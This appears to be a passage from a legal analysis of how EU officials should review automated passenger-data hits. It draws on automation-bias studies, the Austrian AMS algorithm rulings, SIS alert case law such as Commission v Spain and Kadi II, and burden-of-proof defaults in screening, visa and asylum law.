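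The content of the training matters too. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a passenger unit would do better to train new officers on real hits that turned out to be wrong than to show them a slide about automation bias.

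A trial with doctors in Pakistan shows that a general course on AI does not fully protect them from errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the group whose advice had no inserted errors.

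Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of training, which is far more than many officials will ever get.

The evidence for changing the work itself is better in some respects. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that more time helped people move away from a wrong AI suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested display designs with 199 participants. Overreliance fell more when people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for it, than when they were shown an explanation. Participants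 liked these designs least, which may be why software companies seldom build them.

None of these studies used police officers reviewing hits, and most lasted an hour or two. Nobody seems to have shown that a course for real reviewers still improves their decisions a year later. The evidence therefore supports training as one measure among several. A unit that runs a yearly course but keeps its quotas and one-click confirmations is relying on the measure with the least evidence.

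A unit could find out whether its own training works by planting false hits in the officers' queue, as the Dutch regulator suggests. The test needs enough planted hits to distinguish a real improvement from luck. If one officer wrongly confirms 10 of 50 planted hits before a course and 6 of 50 afterwards, luck could easily explain the improvement. Luck is a much less likely explanation if the whole unit goes from 100 out of 500 to 60 out of 500.

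The unit would also have to plant some true hits, because training that only tells officers to distrust the computer may make them reject true hits as well as false ones more often. In the earlier example of 5,000 false and 1,000 true hits, officers who confirmed 10% of the false ones sent 500 innocent people to the police. If a course cut that rate to 5%, it would spare 250 people. But if the same officers began to dismiss a fifth of the true hits, they would let through 200 people the police had reason to look for.

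### Does training make the review real in law?

An Austrian case shows what a court may do with evidence of training. The public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. The model used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health problems, care duties and previous career, but none on motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and the AMS planned to require all its advisers to use it from January 2021.

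Under an internal guideline, advisers had to treat the score as a starting point, discuss it with the job seeker and record any disagreement. Advisers made the final decision. The AMS also gave them instructions and training so that they wouldn't accept the score without question.

In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority nevertheless banned the system unless the AMS could find a proper legal basis. It argued that internal guidelines didn't bind the AMS and that outsiders couldn't check whether advisers followed them. It also feared that shorter appointments would lead advisers to accept the score routinely.

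The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. It held that Article 22 of the GDPR covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guideline, instructions and training showed that the advisers would decide. It treated the concern that advisers would routinely accept the automated result as a question of whether the AMS complied with its duties in practice, which was outside the case.

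The authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), which waited for *SCHUFA* before ruling. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, it annulled the lower court's judgment (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*). It accepted that instructions and training might justify the conclusion that advisers did not rely solely on the score. But the court found that the score could still be decisive for the group in which a person was placed, and in that case the score itself could be the automated decision (paragraph 80).

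The lower court had not established which other factors advisers would consider, how much weight these would have, or how advisers would use the score (paragraph 81). The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for the lower court to establish these facts. If the score proved decisive, the AMS would need a law that authorised this, and the statute governing the AMS contained no such provision (paragraph 84).

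This seems a sensible way to treat training, because training is evidence of what reviewers are likely to do. A court can give it some weight, but the legal question is what influence the score has on the result. An adviser who has taken an excellent course on critical thinking might still have only eight minutes per client and no information beyond what the model used. An experienced adviser might question every score without any formal training.

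On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the model. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes that authority as "meaningful". The court did not allow another ordinary appeal, though an extraordinary one remained possible.

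The AMS tool is no longer available, although Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, concludes that the ruling supports its continued use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data and that the project is over. The ruling is also limited as evidence about real advisers, because the model never went into compulsory use. The judges had to rely largely on how the AMS meant advisers to work, without years of files showing how often advisers disagreed with the score.

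The two Austrian rulings are useful to the Belgian unit mainly as a guide to the evidence it should be able to produce. A certificate of attendance would help a little, but records of the extra information officers looked up, and the hits they rejected because of it, would help much more. Neither ruling binds a Belgian court, and both concern only whether a decision is automated.

### Does a duty of oversight protect bad systems?

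Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Because people can't, he wrote, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". An agency can buy a poor system, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call the resulting language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

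Green's first claim, that people can't catch a machine's mistakes, is too broad. The evidence shows only that they often miss them. Reviewers of passenger data reject most of the hits they see, so they aren't accepting whatever the computer produces, although this doesn't prove that they reject the right ones.

His second claim is harder to answer, because something like it happened in the air-passenger case. The Court accepted screening that mostly flags innocent people, and made its suitability depend on the human check. But the Court also put limits on the screening itself, so human review doesn't excuse every defect. For example, a government can't answer a complaint about a discriminatory profile by pointing out that an officer looks at each hit.

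Abolishing the duty of review would also leave the passenger worse off unless the screening ended too. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it. EU law has no general rule of this kind. But if suitability depends on the human check, a lawyer could argue, by inference from paragraph 124 of the Court's ruling, that a Member State must be able to show that the check works. The Court hasn't said so.

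Langer and colleagues describe two ways to gather such evidence. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but a system could pass even if its overseers catch no errors. Researchers could also measure whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. This takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running tests where the checklist results are inconclusive.

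Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that for many decisions nobody knows the correct answer. It's hard to prove that an officer relied too much on the computer if it isn't clear what an unbiased officer would have decided. This is manageable for a match against a record, because the woman from Casablanca either is the person in the alert or isn't. For a profile hit, there may be no agreed answer to plant in the test. A unit could still give the same 20 files to ten officers and see how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would show that the unit lacks the uniform practice the Court requires, even if its officers have been trained, though agreement wouldn't prove that they were right.

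## Must the reviewer consult the authority that supplied the data?

A well-trained officer with good criteria can compare a booking with an alert, but the alert itself may be wrong. The police who entered it may have misspelt a name, lacked a lawful reason to enter it, or left it in place after a court withdrew the arrest warrant. The officer in Brussels can't see any of this on the screen, but the authority that supplied the alert has the file and could often settle the matter with one message. Yet the PNR Directive doesn't require the officer to ask, and the Court didn't include consultation in its requirements for review in *Ligue des droits humains*. An argument for such a duty has to start from other rulings, most of which don't concern air passengers.

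### How reliable are the records?

The best-known report on this subject from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2018) uses research from 2015 and 2016 on SIS, VIS and Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. About half of the border and visa officials whom FRA interviewed mentioned data entry mistakes. Some came from misspellings or a lack of interpreters, and others involved fingerprints assigned to the wrong person.

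This doesn't mean half the records were wrong, because an official who had seen two bad records in ten years would also have spoken of mistakes. According to The Register's *It would totally help, EU told, if data we held on migrants* (2018), the agency found that biometric data were usually accurate, while names and dates of birth were less so. Quality was also more consistent in Eurodac, which has central quality control, than in VIS, where each Member State checks its own entries. Airline bookings contain names but no fingerprints, so passenger units must match people using the less reliable data.

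Few people complain about incorrect data, which EDRi attributes to their not knowing how to get it corrected. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the records are accurate.

The amount of data has grown since then. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps with digital records, started in October 2025 and should register about 300 million border crossings a year. FRA's *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights* warns border guards that the rate of false results "will never be zero". An error in one record in a thousand would affect 300,000 crossings a year. The EU is also linking its databases, so a mistake in one can harm the same person later in an asylum or immigration procedure.

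A record can also be accurate and still mislead the person who reads it. UK Parliament's *How the system works in practice*, part of a House of Lords committee report from the 2006–07 session, reports that SIS held 894,776 main entries on wanted persons on 1 January 2007. Of these, 752,338 (84%) concerned foreigners whom some Member State wanted kept out. Countries entered these alerts for very different reasons, and the committee heard that two countries entered one for every failed asylum seeker. An officer elsewhere who saw such an alert couldn't tell whether the person was dangerous or had merely lost an asylum case.

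Some SIS alerts now rest on information that countries outside the EU gave to Europol. In a recital published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the legislature tells Europol to act if it learns that such information was incorrect or that a country shared it for political reasons. A reviewer who sees only the alert could not detect either problem.

### Two husbands and two German alerts

Mr Farid, an Algerian, was married to a Spanish woman and lived with his family in Dublin. On 5 February 1999 he flew from Algeria to Barcelona. The Spanish authorities turned him away because Germany had entered an alert in SIS asking other countries to refuse him entry. In September he applied for a visa at the Spanish consulate in Dublin, which refused it in December for the same reason.

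Mr Bouchair, also an Algerian with a Spanish wife, lived in London and wanted to visit relatives and go on holiday with her. The Spanish consulate there refused him a visa in May 2000 and June 2001. It emerged later that he too was the subject of a German alert.

Neither alert gave a reason. Olesti Rayo (2006), in *Sentencia de 31.01.2006, Comisión/España, C-503/03, libre circulación de personas*, traces Mr Farid's alert to a 1994 fine for driving a lorry without a licence, and Mr Bouchair's to a five-month prison sentence he received in 1989 for applying for asylum in Germany under a false identity.

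Both men complained to the European Commission, which took Spain to court. The Court ruled on 31 January 2006 in *Commission v Spain* (C-503/03), and Statewatch's *European Court of Justice rule against Spain on refusal of entry* reproduces the judgment in full.

Spain argued that it had only followed the rules. Under the Schengen Convention, Germany alone was responsible for the accuracy and lawfulness of its alerts, and other countries had to refuse entry to anyone named in one. No rule required Spain to ask Germany for its reasons, except when someone applied for a residence permit. Member States had also agreed not to list family members of EU citizens unless EU law allowed it, so Spain considered an alert reasonable evidence of a real threat (paragraphs 31, 36 and 40).

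The Court accepted part of this, writing that automatic refusal reflects the cooperation between Schengen countries and is essential to managing a common border (paragraph 37). But the two men in the case had a right to enter, because their wives were EU citizens who had used their right to move within the Union. A Member State could refuse them only if they posed a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

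SIS used a much lower standard. If someone had been convicted of an offence that carried at least a year in prison, or had broken immigration rules, a country could enter an alert without assessing whether the person was dangerous (paragraph 48). An alert therefore didn't establish that the person was a threat, which Spain had to decide. The Court treated an alert as evidence that there might be a reason to refuse entry, but required further information to corroborate it (paragraph 53). Spain had broken EU law by refusing both men solely because of the alerts, without first verifying whether they were a threat.

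Spanish officials had identified both men correctly and had read and applied the alerts themselves, so the decision was not fully automated. The case therefore bears on reviewers who carefully confirm a person's identity but check nothing further.

### Is consultation a duty or only a means?

The Court didn't quite hold that Spain had to consult Germany. The operative part of the judgment, which sets out the binding result, requires verification of the threat but doesn't mention consultation. In paragraph 57, though, the Court pointed to SIRENE, a network of national offices that exchange the information behind SIS alerts. It said Member States had set up the network specifically to help authorities that had difficulty enforcing an alert. The press release, which *EU-Hof doet uitspraak over Verdrag van Schengen en Vrij Verkeer van Personen* reproduces, likewise says that the Schengen system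 "has the means" to answer requests.

Read closely, the ruling requires the state to verify the threat, and consulting the authority that supplied the data is the obvious way to do so. If Mr Farid had shown the border police a certified copy of the German decision about the lorry, they could have assessed the threat without contacting anyone. He presumably didn't have one, and the alert was blank, so SIRENE was the only realistic way to find out about the threat. Spain therefore had to either ask Germany or let him in. UK Parliament's summary, that Spain should have sought further information through SIRENE, is right for these facts but too broad as a general rule.

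The Court also imposed a duty on the country that entered the alert, without which a reviewer's duty to consult it would have little effect. Cooperation requires that country to supply enough information to gauge the threat in the specific case, just as it requires the country consulting SIS to give the alert due consideration (paragraph 56). The SIRENE manual of the time set a 12-hour limit for an answer. The Court added that the response time must in any event be reasonable, and that speed is essential when someone is waiting at a border (paragraph 58).

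### What the Commission owed Mr Kadi

The Court went further in a sanctions case. In October 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, largely because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to him. He disputed the allegations in detail, but the Commission kept him on the EU's list.

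The Court ruled against the EU again in July 2013, in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (C-584/10 P), usually called *Kadi II*. Once a listed person has commented on the reasons for the listing, the EU authority must examine "carefully and impartially" whether those reasons are well founded (paragraph 114). The Court cited *Technische Universität München*, the 1991 case about the electron microscope, for this duty. The authority must also assess whether it needs to ask the UN committee, and through it the country that proposed the listing, for more information or evidence (paragraph 115).

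If the person challenges the listing, the authority has the burden of proving that the reasons for it are well founded (paragraph 121). It needn't produce everything the UN committee had, but what it produces must support the reasons it relies on. The Court found that one allegation against Mr Kadi was too vague and that the EU had produced no evidence for the others.

*Kadi II* comes closer than *Commission v Spain* to a rule on consultation, because the Court said the decision-maker may have to approach the supplier of the information. But it left the Commission to assess whether an enquiry was necessary. An authority that already had convincing evidence wouldn't have to write to the UN Sanctions Committee as a formality, but one with only a summary and a detailed denial from the person concerned would find it hard to justify not asking.

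The case also shows that an authority can question data from a body that is not its equal. The UN Security Council had ordered the asset freeze, and all EU Member States must carry out its decisions, yet the Commission still had to examine the grounds for the UN listing. A police officer can therefore hardly object that asking a colleague in another Member State about an alert would be disrespectful.

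### Security services that give no reasons

In two Hungarian cases, the country's own security services supplied the information. Hungarian law required the immigration authorities to follow the services' opinion that someone endangered national security, even if the opinion contained no reasons.

In *GM* (C-159/21), decided in September 2022, the authorities had denied international protection to a Syrian man because two security bodies considered his presence a danger. The Court held that the asylum authority can't simply follow the security bodies' opinion. It must have the relevant information and assess the facts itself. Security services may supply some of that information, including confidential material, but the asylum authority must be free to decide how much weight to give it.

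*NW and PQ* (C-420/22 and C-528/22), from April 2024, concerned two fathers of Hungarian children. NW, a Turkish citizen, lost his permanent residence card after a security opinion issued without reasons, and PQ, a Nigerian citizen, couldn't get a settlement permit for the same reason. If the fathers had to leave the EU, their children might have had to go with them. The Court held that authorities can't refuse or withdraw residence in such a case solely because of a binding opinion issued without reasons. They must first rigorously examine the person's circumstances and whether the decision is proportionate.

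Neither judgment sets out a procedure for consulting the security service. But an official who has received only one sentence saying that a man is dangerous can't make their own assessment without learning more. In practice, the official must get the reasons from the service or find other evidence, much as Spain had to with the German alerts.

### What the SIS rules now require

The legislature has since written some of this into the rules on SIS. According to the UK Parliament, the Commission had proposed removing EU citizens' family members from the refusal list. The Council and the European Parliament kept them on the list but added an express reference to the priority of free-movement law and the use of SIRENE.

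The current text on alerts for refusing entry and stay is *Regulation (EU) 2018/1861 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Articles 26 to 30 require consultation in five situations.

| Article | Situation | Who must contact whom | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26(2) | A hit on someone with free-movement rights | The state that gets the hit consults the state that entered the alert, immediately | They decide without delay what to do |
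| 27 | A state considers giving a residence permit or long-stay visa to someone under another state's alert | The state considering the permit asks first | The other state has 10 days to reply, and silence means no objection |
| 28 | A state wants to enter an alert on someone who holds another state's permit | The state that wants the alert informs the state that gave the permit | If the permit stays valid, no alert |
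| 29 | It turns out that a state has already entered such an alert | The state that entered the alert informs the state that gave the permit | If the permit stays valid, the alert must go |
| 30 | A hit on someone who holds another state's permit | The state that gets the hit informs the state that entered the alert, which starts the Article 29 procedure | The state that got the hit decides on entry under the border rules |

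Consultation under the Regulation doesn't transfer the decision to the supplying authority. Under Article 27, the state considering the permit must take the other state's reasons into account, but it makes the final decision. Under Articles 28 and 29, a state that maintains its residence permit can prevent or remove another state's alert.

The Regulation also deals with blank alerts like the two German ones. Article 22 now requires an alert to state its reason, refer to the decision behind it and indicate the type of ground, such as a previous conviction or an entry ban. This makes some enquiries unnecessary. But a "previous conviction" could be for robbery or something much less serious, and the alert must state the type of offence only if that information is available.

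The details that identify the person can be just as limited. The compulsory minimum includes a surname and a date of birth but not a first name, a photograph or a passport number, which the state must add only if it has them. If an airline passes on a booking without a date of birth and the alert contains only the minimum, the officer can compare only the surname.

The table has no row for an ordinary traveller, such as a Moroccan tourist with no EU relatives and no residence permit. If a check on this tourist produces a hit, these articles give the tourist no right to have anybody consult the state that entered the alert (the issuing state). An official may still ask that state through SIRENE, whose offices must answer requests within 12 hours under Article 8 of the Regulation. If an official has evidence that an alert is factually incorrect or unlawfully stored, Article 44 requires the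 official's state to inform the issuing state within two working days. This helps only after someone has found evidence of an error, which may be hard to do without consulting the issuing state.

The woman from Casablanca has a further problem, because police in another Member State want to arrest her namesake. A related regulation, 2018/1862, governs alerts for arrest. The officer may have less need to consult that state, however, because SIS can hold the full text of a European Arrest Warrant. If the officer can open the warrant and see that it describes a man of 60, he or she doesn't need to send a message.

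### Can these rulings help an air passenger?

None of the four rulings concerned risk profiles or passenger screening. Only *Commission v Spain* began with a computer search, and the officials there erred by trusting the alert, not by trusting the software that found it.

| Ruling | Who supplied the information | Who had to check it | Which right the person relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Commission v Spain* (2006) | German authorities, through SIS | Spanish border and visa authorities | Free movement of an EU citizen's family |
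| *Kadi II* (2013) | A UN committee | The European Commission | Rights of defence and effective judicial protection |
| *GM* (2022) | Hungarian security bodies | The Hungarian asylum authority | EU asylum law |
| *NW and PQ* (2024) | A Hungarian security body | The Hungarian immigration authority | The children's EU citizenship, with Articles 7 and 24 of the Charter |

The main objection to extending the rulings, as the table shows, is that Mr Farid had a right to enter Spain, while a first-time visitor from outside the EU usually has no right to be admitted. The demanding test of a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" comes from free-movement law, so a tourist can't rely on it. One could also argue that the legislature chose carefully whom to protect in Articles 26 to 30 of Regulation 2018/1861, and that judges shouldn't add ordinary tourists.

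This is convincing for the threat test, but less so for the duty to find out whether the information is correct. Passengers have rights to private life and data protection even without a right of entry, and the duty of individual review applies to tourists as much as to EU citizens. For a tourist, the officer mainly has to establish that the alert concerns this person, is still in force and relates to a relevant offence, which is less than Spain had to establish about Mr Farid. If the officer can't establish that from the file, the argument for asking the supplying authority is the same as in Mr Farid's case.

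The Court has also protected people with no right to enter. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), it held that when a state refuses a visa because another state objected, the refusing state must name the objecting state and give the reason for the objection, which it can't do without learning that reason.

Two other sources strengthen the case for a duty to consult. The general principle of good administration requires national authorities to examine all relevant aspects of a case when they implement EU law, and *Kadi II* shows that this can include questioning whoever supplied the accusation. Article 7 of the Law Enforcement Directive also requires authorities, "as far as practicable", to verify the quality of personal data before transmitting them. An officer who forwards a hit to the police is transmitting personal data. If one message could reveal that the alert has expired, verification is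 practicable, at least when there is time to send it.

The best-supported rule would therefore require the officer to ask the supplying authority before forwarding a hit if the officer can't settle a point that decides the outcome and the authority probably can. This is an inference from the rulings and the Directive, and no court has yet applied it to passenger data. A duty to consult on every hit would go beyond these sources, and would be pointless whenever the officer had already settled the matter from a passport number. The legislature can choose a stricter arrangement. Under the ETIAS Regulation, for instance, if only one state supplied the data behind a hit, that state also handles the application.

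### Trust between Member States

The strongest legal argument against consultation is mutual trust, the principle that Member States must normally presume that the others comply with EU law. The Court of Justice called it "of fundamental importance" in Opinion 2/13, on the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. If every country reopened every alert in the Schengen Information System (SIS), the alerts would become merely advisory.

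Advocate General Pikamäe (2022), in *Nachalnik na Rayonno upravlenie Silistra*, extended this considerably in a case about a car. A Bulgarian man had bought the car with a loan from a Norwegian bank and apparently stopped repaying it in May 2016. The car changed hands twice in Bulgaria, and a buyer known as DB acquired it in March 2017. On 24 May, Norway entered an alert for it as a stolen, misappropriated or lost object. Bulgarian police found and seized it in a car park two days later, and handed it over to the bank's representative in July.

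The Bulgarian court that heard DB's complaint doubted whether Norway had ever opened criminal proceedings about the car. It asked for confirmation and learned only that the Norwegian file was closed because the car had gone back. Pikamäe nevertheless concluded that Bulgaria could forbid its police to refuse an alert, even if they had good reason to think Norway should never have entered it. Only the country that enters an alert may assess whether the case justifies one. Other countries can report an error but can't correct it.

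In support, Pikamäe cited *Commission v Spain* for the automatic effect of alerts, but he relied on only part of the judgment. The passage on automatic refusal is in paragraphs 36 and 37. Paragraph 36 opens as a summary of Spain's argument, and the Court began paragraph 38 with "However" before ruling against Spain. Pikamäe's conclusion is also an opinion, not a ruling, and he limited it to objects for seizure. He accepted that other alerts can be open to challenge.

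Police must contact the state that entered an alert even when the alert is for an object. On 4 June 2026, in a similar dispute over a car that Germany was looking for, the Court held that police who get a hit on such an alert must seize the object and contact that state to agree on the next steps (Pingen 2026, *ECJ Clarifies Scope of SIS Rules on Surrender of Seized Objects*). The contact comes after the seizure, which is tolerable for a car that can go back to its owner but less so for a person who has been held overnight.

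The ruling shows that lawyers can't always rely on the Charter. The registered owner complained that Bulgarian law had excluded him from the procedure for handing over the car. The Court held that the Charter didn't apply to that procedure because EU law imposed no specific obligation about it (FRA, *CJEU Case C-326/25 / Judgment*, 2026). The individual review of a passenger is different because the PNR Directive requires it. But national law alone may govern some of what the local police do with the passenger after the unit passes on the hit.

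Mutual trust leaves room for questions. The article *No need to look, trust me* proposes a version of the principle that allows for both trust and distrust, because trust always involves some uncertainty. A reviewer can ask questions without distrusting the authority that supplied the data. An officer who asks whether an alert is still valid trusts the colleague to answer honestly. In *Commission v Spain*, the Court based the supply of further information on the same principle of cooperation that Spain had relied on.

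### Time, workload and secrecy

If the officer in Brussels reviews the hit a day or two before departure, a 12-hour deadline leaves enough time for a question and an answer. If the woman books at the last minute and her name first appears after boarding, that deadline is too long, because the flight from Casablanca takes less than four hours.

The workload depends on when officers have to consult the supplying authority. In the earlier example of a country with 295,000 hits a year, asking about every hit would mean roughly 800 messages a day. The supplying authorities would spend much of their time confirming obvious mismatches, such as a traveller whose date of birth differs from the one on record. At the 2019 rate, about 55,000 of those hits would remain after review, so asking only about these would mean at most about 150 messages a day. Many of the remaining cases would be clear enough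 not to need one.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle when the data come from an intelligence service or a foreign government. The supplying authority may fear for a source, or may have promised a third country not to pass anything on. But the authorities consult each other privately, and neither has to show the passenger the answer at that stage. In *Kadi II* the Court expressly said that the material the Commission might have to request could be confidential. The supplying authority can also often help without revealing its source, for example by confirming a date of birth or the type of offence, or that the alert is still in force.

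For a profile hit, there may be no supplying authority to ask. The officer could ask whoever wrote the rule why it treats certain facts as suspicious and how often its hits have led to anything. The answers might show that the rule is poor, but they can't provide any information about the passenger.

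## What should happen when doubt remains?

Suppose the officer in Brussels has applied the unit's criteria, read the alert and sent a question to the police who entered it, and still can't tell whether the woman from Casablanca is the person the police want. Her plane lands in an hour, and something will happen to her even if the officer leaves the file open. Police will be waiting at the gate if the unit's software forwards every hit that nobody has dismissed by landing, but she will walk through if it forwards only confirmed hits. A duty of review is incomplete if it doesn't set a default for this situation, because whoever configured the software then decides the outcome.

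The burden and standard of proof together set the default outcome when doubt remains. The burden determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the standard determines how strong the evidence must be. Say the officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the passenger is the wanted woman. If the unit must show that she probably is, the officer has to dismiss the hit. If the unit needs only a reasonable suspicion, the officer can perhaps forward it. If the passenger had to prove that she was someone else, the officer could forward it even at 5%.

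### Identity, record and risk

The officer may doubt whether the hit concerns this passenger, whether the alert is right, or whether the person poses the risk the system is meant to detect. Resolving one of these doubts may leave the others open. When Spain turned Mr Farid away in 1999, his identity was certain and the German alert was real, but nobody in Spain knew whether he was dangerous.

The evidence for each is in a different place. The passenger carries the best proof of her identity. The supplying authority has the file that shows whether the alert is still valid, and the passenger may not know that the alert exists. Often nobody knows the risk, because it depends on what someone intends to do.

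Small doubts also add up. Suppose the officer is 80% sure that the alert concerns the passenger, 90% sure that it is still valid and 70% sure that the offence falls under the PNR Directive. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three points are true is only about 50%. An officer who checks only whether each point is probably true would forward this hit without noticing that at least one of them is about as likely as not to be false.

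### What paragraph 204 settles

The CJEU set a default for air passengers in paragraph 204 of *Ligue des droits humains*. The unit may not pass on a result if, after the review, it has nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime. It must also withhold the result if it has "reason to believe" that the screening leads to discriminatory results.

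The burden is therefore on the unit. The passenger doesn't have to explain anything, and if the officer finds nothing either way, the hit goes no further. The Court asked what the unit has "following that review", which would make little sense if the hit alone were enough. That also answers a government that might use the error figures to argue that a hit is suspicious in itself, because a flagged passenger is far more likely to be of interest than an ordinary one if about one hit in six is correct.

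The standard is low, however. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley* (1990), a case about arrests in Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights described reasonable suspicion as facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. The facts about an innocent person can easily meet that test. In the earlier example, where a unit sends 1,500 people to the police and 500 of them are innocent, the officers could have complied with paragraph 204 in every case. The rule protects a passenger when there is nothing against her, but once there are grounds for suspicion, any remaining doubt counts against her.

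The rule on discrimination is more generous to passengers. The unit must hold back a result if it has reason to believe the result is discriminatory, even without proof. The Court joined the two conditions with "or", so, read literally, the rule applies even if there is a reasonable suspicion against the passenger. In the earlier example of a profile that flagged 300 people, 240 of them from one minority, the unit would have to hold back all 300 results, including those for any actual smugglers, once it had reason to believe that the profile discriminated. The Court didn't discuss whether an officer who has independent evidence against one of the 300 may send that evidence instead.

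Governments may want a lower threshold for terrorism, and the Court accepted one elsewhere in the judgment. When the police request a passenger's data after the flight, they need a reasonable suspicion against that person in a serious-crime case. In a terrorism case, they need only objective material suggesting that the data could contribute effectively to fighting terrorist offences (paragraph 220). Paragraph 204, which concerns screening before the flight, makes no such distinction. The difference seems deliberate, or at least defensible, because a later request concerns a specific case, while screening covers everyone on board.

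### Why a visa applicant gets the opposite default

On 7 November 2010 Mr Koushkaki, an Iranian, applied for a visa at the German embassy in Tehran. The embassy refused because he hadn't proved that he could pay for the trip. After he appealed, the embassy instead cited significant doubt that he would go home before the visa expired, since he hadn't shown any economic ties to Iran. The Administrative Court in Berlin asked whether it had to be convinced that he would leave, or whether it was enough to have no reasonable doubt that he would.

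In *Rahmanian Koushkaki v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a reasonable doubt about an applicant's intention to leave justifies refusing a visa. The applicant must supply reliable documents "capable of dispelling doubts" about that intention, and these doubts may come from the general situation in his country or from well-known migration flows (paragraph 72). An applicant with a clean record can therefore have to dispel doubts created by other people's conduct.

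Parts of the ruling favour applicants. The Court rejected the harsher of the two tests that the Berlin court had suggested, so the authorities don't have to be certain that an applicant will leave (paragraph 68). A consulate must also examine the applicant's individual circumstances, including family, income and earlier stays, and may refuse a visa only on a ground listed in the Visa Code (paragraphs 55 and 69).

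Reasonableness is the decisive standard in both judgments, but the burden of meeting it falls on different parties. The passenger unit must have a reasonable suspicion before it acts against someone, whereas the visa applicant must remove any reasonable doubt before the consulate acts in his favour.

The obvious explanation is that the legislature wrote "reasonable doubts" into Article 32(1)(b) of the Visa Code, but there are also reasons why it could do so. Mr Koushkaki applied for a visa, knew what the consulate would examine and had the best access to evidence about his own life. The woman from Casablanca asked the passenger unit for nothing and doesn't know that an officer is looking at her file, so she can't dispel any doubts. The consulate also had a different kind of question to answer, because it had to predict what a man would do months later, which no document can prove.

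The Visa Code supports this explanation. A reasonable doubt about whether an applicant will leave is enough to refuse a visa, but under Article 34 a consulate may annul a visa it has already issued only where it "becomes evident" that the conditions were not met. Even if the applicant and the facts are the same, the authority needs more evidence to annul because it is taking away something the person already has.

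The words "reasonable doubts" don't apply to every ground for refusing a visa. In *Koushkaki*, the Court distinguished doubts about whether the applicant will leave from the separate ground that the applicant is a threat to public policy or security (paragraph 66), to which those words don't apply. They also don't apply to the ground that the applicant "is a person for whom an alert has been issued" in SIS. If a consulate can't tell whether an alert concerns the applicant or someone with the same name, *Koushkaki* doesn't clearly allow it to refuse the visa because of that alert. Consulates do have a wide discretion in assessing the facts (paragraph 60), but discretion to assess whether the applicant is the person in the alert doesn't amount to permission to refuse without deciding that question.

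### Defaults in the new asylum rules

EU asylum law contains some of the clearest defaults, including one on age, and the 2026 reform kept and partly rewrote them. The Asylum Procedures Regulation (text on EUR-Lex) covers applications lodged since 12 June 2026, while the old directive still governs earlier ones. If the authorities doubt whether an applicant is under 18, Article 25 allows an assessment by qualified professionals, including a psychosocial one. The authorities may not rely solely on the applicant's looks or behaviour, and they must treat available documents as genuine unless there is evidence to the contrary. If doubts remain, they may use a medical examination as a last resort. If the result is inconclusive, or gives a range that includes an age below 18, such as 17 to 20, the state must assume that the applicant is a minor.

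Mistakes about age are serious because unaccompanied minors are generally exempt from the asylum procedure at the border, according to European Commission slides that accompany *Age assessments and representation* (2026), a presentation by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Treating a child as an adult can put the child through a procedure designed for adults, while treating an adult as a child costs the state some money and takes up a place in a children's home.

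Even this default has gaps. A state that stops after the psychosocial assessment might argue that the presumption doesn't apply, because it refers to the result of the assessment in "this paragraph", which covers medical examinations. The Council of the European Union's *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors* (2026) describes the rule more simply, as a presumption that the applicant is a minor if doubts remain. That reading fits the purpose better, since otherwise a state could escape the presumption by skipping the medical examination. If an applicant refuses the examination, the authorities may treat the refusal as no more than a rebuttable presumption of adulthood.

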